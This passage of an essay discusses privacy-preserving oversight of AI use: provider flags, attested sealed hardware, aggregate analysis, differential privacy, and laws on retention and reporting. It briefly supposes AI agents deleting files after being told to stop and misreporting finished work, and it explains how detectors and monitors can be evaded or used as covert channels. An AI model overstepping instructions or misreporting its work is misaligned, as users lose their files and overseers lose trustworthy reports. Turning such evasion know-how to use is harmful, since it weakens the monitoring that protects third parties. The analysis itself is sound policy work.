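The designs have become very similar, and the most important difference is what the provider learns from a flag. OpenAI always learns the type and severity of what was flagged, so it can act even if the customer does nothing. Anthropic emphasises that the customer's own staff take over after a flag. It keeps the right to enforce its usage policy but doesn't state in the announcement whether it receives a copy of each flag. If it doesn't, a customer could ignore a warning without Anthropic finding out.

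Neither design helps a developer much in fixing its model. Suppose an agent at an insurance company keeps deleting files after an employee has told it to stop. OpenAI might receive "disobedience, high severity", which would be enough to count the failure but not to find its cause. For that, the insurer would have to send the transcript. It has good reason to, since it lost files and wants a better agent, but its lawyers may take weeks to agree.

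### Proving which program reads the data

A customer can check that the files are in its own account and can get a log of who opened them from its cloud provider. But it can't see what the AI provider's software does with the text after decrypting it, and that software could secretly save a copy. Wherever the files are stored, the AI provider could also copy the text when a prompt arrives, because the model has to process every prompt on the provider's servers to answer it.

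*Confidential computing* addresses this problem with hardware. A processor runs a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed region whose memory the processor encrypts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that even someone with full control of the server can't read what is inside. The sealed region protects data while a program is using it, whereas ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit.

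The customer also needs to know which program is in the sealed region. *Remote attestation* provides the evidence:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the customer has approved.
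4. If they match, the customer's software sends its data, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read it.

Meta already uses this method for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone compares the program's measurements with a ledger that a third party keeps. Without that ledger, Meta could run one program for most people and a different one for somebody it wanted to watch. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta and makes it harder to single anyone out.

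OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted while the model processes them inside attested hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company introduced it on 29 September and began a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. OpenAI is still adding computing capacity for a wider release and has not given a date. The system would close the gap that Private Safety Processing leaves, because OpenAI's staff could read neither the stored copy nor the prompt as the model answered it.

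*OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both replacing promises not to look at data with architecture that makes looking impossible. This describes what OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to do, but it overstates what Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers. Anthropic's announcement includes no attestation, so customers have to trust its description of the monitoring software. OpenAI's August announcement of Private Safety Processing didn't offer attestation either. Anthropic has studied sealed hardware, in a report on confidential inference written with the security company Pattern Labs.

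Attestation can show a bank that its data went to the program with a certain fingerprint, but somebody still has to read that program and work out what it does. The fingerprint is useless to outsiders, such as the bank's customers or a regulator, unless the provider publishes it along with the code or lets an independent auditor inspect the code.

The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the sealed regions of recent Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys that the chips use for attestation. With those keys, an attacker could make an unapproved program look like an approved one. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most attackers lack but the company running the data centre has. Customers want sealed hardware partly so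 that they don't have to trust that company.

Even so, sealed hardware makes cheating much harder. A curious employee can no longer open a file to read customers' prompts, and a company that wanted to read them would have to tamper with its own machines and keep everyone involved quiet. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions the further benefit that a court can obtain less, since a provider can't hand over text it can't read.

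### Learning from totals

An overseer often doesn't need to know about any particular customer. Totals may be enough for a developer to find out whether agents commonly misreport finished work, or whether a new kind of scam is spreading.

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), was an early system for this purpose. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify a person. Analysts can explore the resulting map of topics from broad categories down to narrow ones. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the pattern of topics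 with 94% accuracy.

Clio also helped detect misuse, including a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio exposed mistakes in the company's other safety software as well. That software had missed some harmful material when users asked for it as a translation, and had wrongly flagged people working out combat statistics for the game *Dungeons & Dragons*.

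To remove the spam network, though, Anthropic had to identify the accounts in the group. If Clio had completely protected everyone's identity, it could have shown that the spam existed but not who was sending it. Anthropic therefore let a small number of authorised staff link groups to accounts. Their access makes Clio useful for enforcement, but it also requires users to trust Anthropic's internal rules.

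This kind of monitoring can also miss rare problems. Suppose a system drops every group with fewer than 1,000 accounts. If an agent's mistake with insurance policies affects 50 people, analysts will never see a group for it. A lower threshold would reveal more such faults, but it would also produce descriptions of groups so small that somebody might recognise Ruth in them.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used software to classify a large sample of conversations so that no researcher read any messages. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, added a mathematical guarantee of privacy to a version of the Clio method. Google has also combined such a guarantee with sealed hardware to study how people use AI in the Recorder app on its phones. Clio relies on a model following instructions to omit private details, which models sometimes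 fail to do. Google's two systems limit what anyone could learn about a person even if the model makes mistakes.

### Differential privacy and its limit

The guarantee is *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. A system adds randomness to its results so that they would be almost as likely whether or not any one person's records were in the data. For every possible result,

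P(result with Ruth's records) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them)

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stronger. At ε = 0 the results don't depend on Ruth at all, so they can't depend on anyone. At ε = 1, which many researchers regard as strong, her records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

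This works very well for counting. Suppose that agents misreported a task to 2,800 of a million users last week. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so the developer can achieve ε = 1 by adding random noise with an average size of 1. It might publish 2,799 or 2,802. Fewer than 1 in 100 such figures would be off by more than 5, and nobody could tell from the figure whether Ruth was one of the 2,800.

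Privacy loss adds up as more results are published. If the developer published such a count every week for a year at ε = 1, the total loss for someone whose records were in every count could reach 52. To keep the yearly total at 1, the developer could add noise with an average size of 52 each week. That noise is still less than 2% of a count of 2,800, so the developer could follow the trend quite accurately.

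Finding individuals is a completely different matter. Take the detector from the earlier example of false alarms, which flags a guilty person with probability 0.99 and an innocent one with probability 0.001. If the flag is to satisfy differential privacy, then

0.99 ≤ e^ε × 0.001, so ε ≥ ln 990 ≈ 6.9

At that level, one person's records can make a result 990 times as likely. The table shows what happens if the overseer requires a smaller ε but still flags only 0.1% of innocent people.

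| ε | Largest share of guilty people the detector can flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6.9 | 99% |

Under differential privacy with ε set to 1, an overseer that catches 99% of guilty people must also flag at least 97% of innocent ones. No algorithm can avoid this, because the limit follows from the definition. A useful flag has to be much more likely for a guilty person than for an innocent one, while differential privacy requires the two probabilities to be close.

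Some organisations use larger values. The US Census Bureau used a total of about 19.6 for the 2020 census population figures that states use to draw electoral districts. But it spread that total over an enormous number of statistics about places, while an overseer would use its 6.9 on one fact about one person, whether that person seems dangerous.

The two methods can still work together. A customer could receive flags that identify an account, while the provider could publish differentially private totals of how many flags its software raised in each category and how many customers confirmed. Those totals would give outsiders some of the evidence about detection that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't yet published, with almost no loss of privacy for anyone.

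### The provider's software still reads everything

All these designs limit what people see, but a program still reads every message, so they do little for people who wanted a choice about being monitored. People who object only to human readers still have to trust that the program does what the provider claims. Publishing its code would help, but attackers could then test requests against the detector until some got through. The provider could instead show the code to an auditor in confidence. The audit would be hard, because a modern classifier is a large neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights which messages it will flag.

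It is easier to check how much the program can send out. Suppose each alert gives one of ten categories and one of four levels of severity, which makes 40 possible alerts. Each one can carry at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information. A program secretly using its alerts to pass on a customer's text would need about 1,000 of them to send a hundred words. Even without understanding the classifier, an auditor could therefore prevent most leaks by capping the number of alerts and fixing when the program sends them.

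Updates complicate this because providers have to change their detectors as attackers change their methods, and somebody has to approve the new fingerprint of each version. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals and incident handling (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). If approval takes a month, the detector will be a month out of date, but if the provider can approve its own updates, customers have to trust the provider again.

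### When the flag is about the customer

Sending flags to the customer works badly when the customer is misusing the model. At a company with four staff, the person flagged may be the one who reads the flag.

OpenAI's system handles this better, as long as OpenAI acts on the category and severity it receives. But if most flags are wrong, a provider that can't read the content will often act against innocent customers. OpenAI lets them appeal by sharing the relevant material, though this is only voluntary in a limited sense if the alternative is losing the account. As with Peppet's crates of oranges, a customer that doesn't share it may look as if it has something to hide.

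Users with the strictest duties of confidentiality will find it hardest to appeal. A law firm defending someone accused of hacking might trigger a cyber flag with legitimate work but be unable to show OpenAI the client's documents. It could first remove the names with a tool such as Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released in April 2026 to mask personal information. But names are often the least sensitive part, and the line of defence itself may be confidential. An independent reviewer with a legal duty of secrecy could read the documents and give OpenAI only a verdict, which would be structured transparency with a person in place of the program.

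### Evidence that is harder to reach

Gogia, the analyst, argues that zero data retention moves the work of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. He also notes that Private Safety Processing isn't meant to be a forensic record. A provider investigating a campaign against several companies would have to ask each for its logs, and some would refuse or respond slowly. Comparing content across customers, which helps expose coordinated attacks, becomes much harder when each customer keeps its own records.

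In December 2023, Meta introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger, which meant it could no longer read users' messages. Reports of child sexual abuse material then fell by about 40% in a year, or 6.9 million reports, according to the IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material*. The IWF, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, attributes the fall to weaker detection and sees no evidence that abuse declined. Many of the lost reports may not have led to an investigation, so the figure doesn't show how many offenders escaped. But it suggests that a company can quickly lose a great deal of evidence when it gives up the ability to read what its users write.

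OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to avoid this by keeping automated review, so their designs are less drastic than Meta's. A provider that ran models in sealed hardware with no monitoring would be a closer match. Competition for customers who want privacy could lead a company to offer this.

Customers may also keep records badly. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that businesses can store monitoring data under their own retention policies. If a business deleted its logs after a week, a detector that needed a month of them would miss slow attacks, so the provider would have to require a minimum period. A dishonest customer might also edit its logs. The provider could detect any later change by keeping a hash of each record, with a random value mixed in so that nobody could guess the text, and would not need to keep any of the content. Trask and Bluemke's list includes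 input verification for this sort of problem.

### What else the software might look for

Once a company has software that reads everything and reports a few things, it can easily expand what the software reports. Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it planned to have iPhones check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before users uploaded them to its cloud storage. An interviewer asked Apple's head of privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, whether the company had created a framework for finding other kinds of content. According to MacRumors' *Apple Privacy Chief Explains 'Built-in' Privacy Protections in Child Safety Features* (2021), he replied that a check on a server would be easier to change without users' knowledge than one on the phone.

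Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. In August 2023, Neuenschwander himself wrote to a campaign group that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". His earlier argument also counts against the AI companies' systems, because OpenAI and Anthropic operate the detectors and can change them without altering anything the customer owns.

Attestation could make changes to what a detector looks for visible. If customers' software accepted only approved versions of the detector, and each version came with a public list of categories, a provider couldn't secretly start looking for criticism of a government, for example. The provider could still do so openly, and a government could order it to. With sealed hardware, customers would know about the change and could leave if another company offered a comparable model without it.

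Some additions to the list would be welcome. The categories Anthropic names are mostly about attackers, and a list that included agents acting without permission would have helped Ruth much more. The main issue is who has to agree before the list grows. A large bank can insist on a contract that gives it a say, as the banks did over storage and keys, but the people whose accounts and letters the software reads have no contract with the AI company.

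## Whether access may be required, and when consent justifies it

A bank can bargain over who holds its logs, and Ruth can stop using her agent, but a law could take away both choices. Legislators can require an AI provider to keep records of use, search them for signs of harm, or report what it happens to find. The first two duties compel access to users' data, while a duty to report only governs what the provider does with information it already has. Most existing law requires only reporting, and anyone who wants to require more has to argue for it.

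### An argument in four premises

1. Some uses of AI can cause grave harm to people other than the user.
2. Overseers can't detect those uses without user data.
3. Voluntary sharing misses the users whom overseers most need to find.
4. Safeguards can keep the loss of privacy in proportion to the harm prevented.

If all four are true, a government may require access, much as it requires airline passengers to have their bags scanned.

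Few people reject the first premise outright, but critics can say that it would justify too much. A library book can help a poisoner and a telephone can help a kidnapper, yet democracies don't normally make libraries report what people read or phone companies record every call. Defenders of compulsory access therefore have to show that AI is different. Their best argument is that an AI system can carry out a harmful task as well as explain it, as when extortionists used a stolen key to run attacks on other organisations. This argument is strong for cyberattacks and perhaps for biological weapons, but weak for most of what usage policies forbid, such as spam. It also doesn't apply to Ruth's agent, whose mistake mainly hurt her own family. The premise therefore supports compulsion only for a short list of severe harms, though the list could include model failures in which an agent attacks strangers.

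Critics of the second premise can point to other ways of preventing the same harms. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers, and AI providers can verify who is asking about toxins. But these checks don't reveal a stolen login, and a classifier has to read a request to block it, so overseers do need some user data. That doesn't show they need everyone's conversations for a month. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published how many attacks they catch only because they stored past requests, so a legislator who required thirty days of retention would be guessing at the benefit.

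The third premise rests on opt-in selection, and for misuse it is hard to dispute. But compulsion also has a selection problem, because someone planning harm can download a model and run it privately, or use a provider in a country without the law. Suppose that 1,000 people intend serious harm, 700 of them move to unmonitored models, and the detector catches 90% of the rest. The law would then find 270 people by monitoring everybody. That is still far more than a voluntary scheme would have found, and some of the 700 may have had to settle for a weaker model. A law would also apply to every provider in the country, so none would lose customers to a local rival with better privacy terms.

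The fourth premise matters most, because the first three are about equally true of telephones. Callers can plan murders, the police need call data to detect them, and murderers don't volunteer that data. Proportion separates a reasonable law from mass surveillance. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on a bill that would regulate chatbots, describes Canada's constitutional test for laws that authorise searches. Such a law must balance privacy against the state's aim and intrude no more than is reasonably necessary. To apply this test to AI monitoring, a court would want to know how much harm the monitoring prevents and how much a less intrusive rule would prevent, but for the most part nobody has measured either.

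Safeguards can also be weak from the start. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) describes a Canadian Senate committee's votes on Bill C-22, which would make communications providers retain metadata (records such as who contacted whom and when). On 25 November the committee added a requirement that measures be "necessary and proportionate", over the objections of the bill's sponsor and police witnesses. But it defeated an amendment that would have limited retention to data the providers already collect, and an attempt to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie. Geist, a Canadian law professor who opposes much of the bill, considers the first vote a real gain. The result is still odd, because officials will have to decide whether a general duty to store data about everyone can be proportionate when it isn't tied to a specific need.

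A defender can reply that legislators could write stronger terms. They could make the law expire unless they renew it, require a judge's approval before anyone reads a named person's records, and give an independent auditor the right to test the detector. They could also require a design in which the customer holds the text and the provider receives only a safety signal. Those terms make the fourth premise plausible for a few severe harms. The other three premises aren't enough unless the law has these terms and someone measures what the monitoring catches.

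### Whether users' agreement is free and informed

If users validly agreed to oversight, nobody would have to compel them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a demanding standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Authorities judging whether consent is free give great weight to whether a company made its service conditional on a use of data that the service doesn't need.

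Anthropic's June rule made access to its best model, Fable 5, conditional on data retention. The rule can be defended as an ordinary offer, because nobody is entitled to Fable 5 and a customer who refused it was no worse off than before it existed. This defense seems right as long as comparable models are sold on other terms. It is less convincing if every leading provider sets the same condition, or if an employer expects its staff to use the model and they could lose their jobs for refusing. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that users must be able to refuse data uses a service doesn't need without giving up the service, if necessary by paying an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. By that standard, consent can't justify retention on a consumer plan that offers no way to avoid it.

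When a business such as a bank accepts data retention, it agrees to a contract with advice from lawyers, so there is little reason to doubt that it chose freely. But its agreement doesn't mean that its employees have consented, or that the customers whose accounts they discuss with the model have.

Users also can't easily be informed about uses that nobody has thought of yet. An overseer looking for unfamiliar failures can't list them in advance, and a court may later demand the records, as happened in the New York Times case. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* describes an inquiry by four Canadian regulators into OpenAI's use of scraped web pages, licensed data and users' conversations. In May 2026 the regulators concluded that OpenAI's initial training of its early models had broken federal and provincial privacy law,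 according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. The inquiry was about training, but its questions about consent and transparency also apply to safety monitoring.

Medical researchers have a partial solution. People who donate tissue can't know which studies will use it, so they often consent to a field of research and let a committee approve each study. Ruth could likewise agree to "checks on whether my agent followed my instructions". An independent body would approve new checks of that kind, and the provider would have to ask her again about anything else. She would know less than the GDPR's requirement of "specific" consent suggests, but more than she learns now from a privacy policy.

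However good Ruth's consent is, she can't consent for her sister, so a scheme that is voluntary for Ruth is already compulsory for her sister. One reply is that people have always told others' secrets, and that a rule requiring everyone's consent would also forbid spam filters. That is true, but it means that an overseer needs some justification other than consent for reading the sister's email, even when the user is willing.

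### Doing without consent

Under the GDPR a company can process ordinary personal data without consent if it has a *legitimate interest*. It has to pass three tests:

1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The processing is necessary, so no less intrusive method would serve the purpose as well.
3. The rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it, given what they could reasonably expect.

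The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, applied these tests to AI models in December 2024. It accepted, for example, that improving cybersecurity could be a legitimate interest. In June 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, advised that developers can often rely on legitimate interest to build AI systems if they add safeguards, such as an easy way for people to object.

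Preventing serious misuse would easily pass the first test. The second is harder for retention, because a provider would have to show that checking requests as they arrive isn't good enough. The third depends on the design. A user might reasonably expect software to check for attacks on the service but not expect a contractor to read about her therapist. She can also object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This basis suits misuse detection much better than consent does, since a misuser could withdraw consent. Consent remains the better basis for studying the details of Ruth's tasks, because the developer needs only some users to agree.

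The GDPR gives health data extra protection, and a legitimate interest isn't enough to process them. The thread in Ruth's inbox shows that her mother is in hospital. Explicit consent would allow an overseer to read it, but that consent would have to come from her mother. The GDPR also allows processing under a law that serves a substantial public interest, if the law is proportionate and contains suitable safeguards. In Europe, a statute may therefore be the soundest basis for reading sensitive material about people whom the overseer can't ask. This is a reason to legislate even if every user is happy to share.

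### Duties that exist now

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, though the main ones haven't taken effect yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the business that uses the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life ("post-market monitoring") and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

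According to the law firm Cooley, legislators postponed these rules in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Post-market monitoring depends on the same definition of high risk, so in practice it is postponed too. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, however, have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. The Act has also prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people who haven't consented, since 2 December 2026.

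A log kept for six months would still have existed when the pipe burst, five months after the policy was cancelled. But an agent that answers someone's email isn't on the high-risk list, so nobody would have had to keep a log for Ruth. A company that used an agent to reject her job application would have had to keep one. The Act gives priority to decisions that organisations make about people, and provides much less protection for people whose own agents fail them.

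American law takes a narrower approach to child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of what appears to be such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible, and must then preserve what it reported for a year. Large providers that knowingly fail to report face fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure. The statute expressly doesn't require providers to search for the material. One constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary is that a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent, and a court could then throw out what it found without a warrant.

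Newer chatbot rules do require a kind of searching. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, makes companion chatbot platforms adopt protocols to detect and respond to users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026). A provider can't do that unless software examines what every user writes. The committee also describes a further California proposal that would have required human review. If a user twice expressed an intent to harm themselves or someone else within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop until a human moderator had reviewed the messages in context. That review might save a life, but it would also let a stranger read what someone wrote at their worst moments, and users might learn to avoid expressing such an intent a second time.

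### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to DW, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed five children and a teacher at a school before killing herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

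OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its software had flagged conversations describing gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. OpenAI has confirmed that staff decided against alerting the police, CP24 (2026) reported.

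More access would not have changed that decision, because OpenAI already had the conversations, its software had flagged them, and people had reviewed them. A different rule about when to call the police might have changed it. The better argument for access comes from what happened after the ban. O'Leary says that the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only once her name was public. To recognise a banned user who returns, a provider has to keep identifying details and some record of why it banned them.

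OpenAI now uses more flexible criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a date. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria, which the company had begun revising some months before the letter. O'Leary also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of returning users, but didn't mention whether OpenAI had reviewed accounts it had already banned, which would have been an obvious use for stored records.

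Whether looser criteria are an improvement depends on how many harmless people get referred to the police. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people a provider refers would otherwise carry out an attack, and a police visit prevents half of those attacks. The police then make 2,000 visits for each attack they prevent. If an attack kills eight people, that is 250 visits per life saved, which seems well worth it if an officer asks some questions and checks for guns. Under looser criteria, perhaps only 1 in 100,000 of the people referred would have attacked anyone. Saving a life would then take 25,000 visits, many of them to people in despair who had believed they were talking in private, and some of those visits would end badly. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which case is closer to reality, because the company has published how many referrals it made but not what came of them.

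Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California over the failure to warn, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general asked the federal government the same month to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating and ordered OpenAI to produce documents, but the company has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The public regulator therefore has to go to court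 to find out what OpenAI did about conversations that the company could read without asking anyone.

### What Canada's bill would require

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed it but thought it fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to break off a conversation if the user expressed an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence, and direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a human. The operator would also have to give a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for telling the police about threats to life, and report how often and in what circumstances it had done so. The public version of this information would leave out the circumstances.

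So the chatbot duties in the bill don't include calling the police. An operator with no criteria could comply by saying it has none. The government could add duties, since the bill lets it make regulations on how operators handle users who express violent intentions. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, complains that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to regulations. He also quotes an opposition MP who said that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. A parliamentary committee was still holding hearings at the start of December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

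The bill handles research more carefully. The regulator could order a company to give accredited researchers access to its data, but only to data on a list that the company must submit. For chatbots, that list excludes the content of conversations. Researchers could perhaps study how often a safeguard was triggered, but they couldn't read the conversations to see whether it worked. This protects users' privacy very well but makes many model failures impossible to study.

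| Law | Records the provider must keep | What it must look for | What it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Event logs, at least six months | Problems in how the system performs | Serious incidents |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Material it has reported, one year | Nothing | Apparent material it knows about |
| California's SB 243 | No user records | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Yearly totals |
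| Canada's Bill C-34, chatbots (proposed) | No user records | Intentions of suicide, self-harm or serious violence | Criteria for telling police, if any, and numbers |

Penalties could lead companies to report more than the text requires. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will affect what AI companies pass to the police. A company that can be fined for not reporting, but loses nothing by reporting an innocent person, has a reason to report too much, as banks have had for decades.

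### Reports from banks

American banks and many other businesses must file a suspicious activity report with the government when they suspect a customer of laundering money or committing certain other crimes. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, counted 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier (*Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Businesses also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000, which they must file even when nothing looks suspicious.

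FinCEN doesn't publish the share of reports that anyone uses, but some of its figures give an idea of how investigators use them.

| Measure, fiscal year 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Searches of the database by officials | 63.9 million |
| New tax-crime investigations whose main subject appeared in at least one filing | 88.6% |
| New tax-crime investigations that began with a filing | 11.7% |
| Active FBI investigations of complex financial crime linked to filings | 38.8% |
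| Active FBI investigations of international terrorism linked to filings | 15.1% |

People under investigation in the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or 0.4% of the total. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because other agencies search them too and a report may matter years later. But it suggests that most reports concern people the FBI isn't investigating. FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of the database, and 90% said it had helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that its surveys have response rates below 80%, which may make the results less useful. Satisfied users may also have been more likely to answer.

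The gap between 88.6% and 11.7% is the most useful figure for AI. Bank records are very helpful for investigating people already under suspicion, but much less often prompt the suspicion. If AI records are similar, a government would gain more by letting investigators obtain a suspect's stored conversations with a warrant than by having providers report everything that looks odd. That would favour some retention but little routine reporting. The comparison is imperfect because a tax investigator has years to build a case, while someone trying to stop an attack may have days.

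Bank reporting also shows how a duty can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, and inflation has since brought many ordinary transactions under the rule. Congress has also widened the system deliberately, especially after the attacks of September 2001. It now covers casinos and money-transfer companies and is used to investigate drug cartels, sextortion and Iranian oil. The system keeps growing partly because many of these causes are good, which makes each addition easy to defend, and because the data are already there. Penalties, which exceeded $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, add to the pressure to grow. A law on AI reports could counter this by making the government publish how many reports led to any action, and by expiring if too few did.

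The system lets banks share information with each other to trace laundering that runs through several of them, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. It would be worth letting AI providers do something similar against people who split a dangerous project between several companies, as long as the law limited the sharing to severe harms.

### Scanning private messages

A second precedent comes from the fight against child sexual abuse. Messaging companies can scan messages on their own servers, but not if they are end-to-end encrypted. The proposed way round this is *client-side scanning*, in which software on the user's phone checks a message before encrypting it. Apple planned something similar for photos but dropped the plan.

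In 2021 the EU passed a temporary law that let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages, as an exception to its rules on confidential communications. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that could have made scanning compulsory, even for encrypted messages. Opponents call both laws "Chat Control". The permanent one is still under negotiation. In early March 2026, members of the European Parliament backed a narrower extension of the temporary law by 458 votes to 103, the Parliament reported. Talks with national governments failed, and later that month members rejected the Commission's version of the extension by 311 to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. The temporary law lapsed in early April.

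The law was revived within four months. EDRi, a campaign group that opposes scanning, explains how in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026). Governments sent the text to a second reading, at which it would pass unless an absolute majority of 360 members voted to reject it. Only 314 did, while 276 wanted to keep it and more than 100 were absent. Members did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning, including client-side scanning. The revived law runs until 3 April 2028, by which time the temporary measure will have lasted almost seven years. Its expiry dates gave opponents repeated chances to narrow it, which they used. But how well an expiry date works as a safeguard depends on the rules for renewal, so a legislature that wants AI monitoring to be temporary should require a majority vote to continue it rather than to stop it.

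Meta's reports of abuse fell after it encrypted Messenger, which suggests that scanning does find abuse. Its reliability depends on what it looks for. Software finds known images by comparing each file with a list of fingerprints, and a match is rarely wrong. It needs a classifier to find new images, and it has to interpret conversations to find adults grooming children. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that negotiators on the permanent law have provisionally left out encrypted messages, but still disagree about whether companies may scan for new images and grooming, and whether scanning should be limited to specific suspects with a judge's approval.

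Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. On 2 December, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that civil society groups fear the negotiators are putting surveillance back into the law. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December.

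These rules protect messages between people, so they probably don't cover what someone types to a chatbot. But most AI monitoring is closer to detecting grooming than to matching known images. Software can't check a list of fingerprints to find a planned shooting or a weapons project split into parts. It has to judge what a user means, and it will often be wrong. According to EDRi, members of the European Parliament voted 322 to 255 in July to limit all scanning to specific suspects, and by a wider margin, 346 to 254, to ban scanning for grooming. Both majorities would have been enough under normal rules, but they fell short of the 360 votes needed at a second reading.
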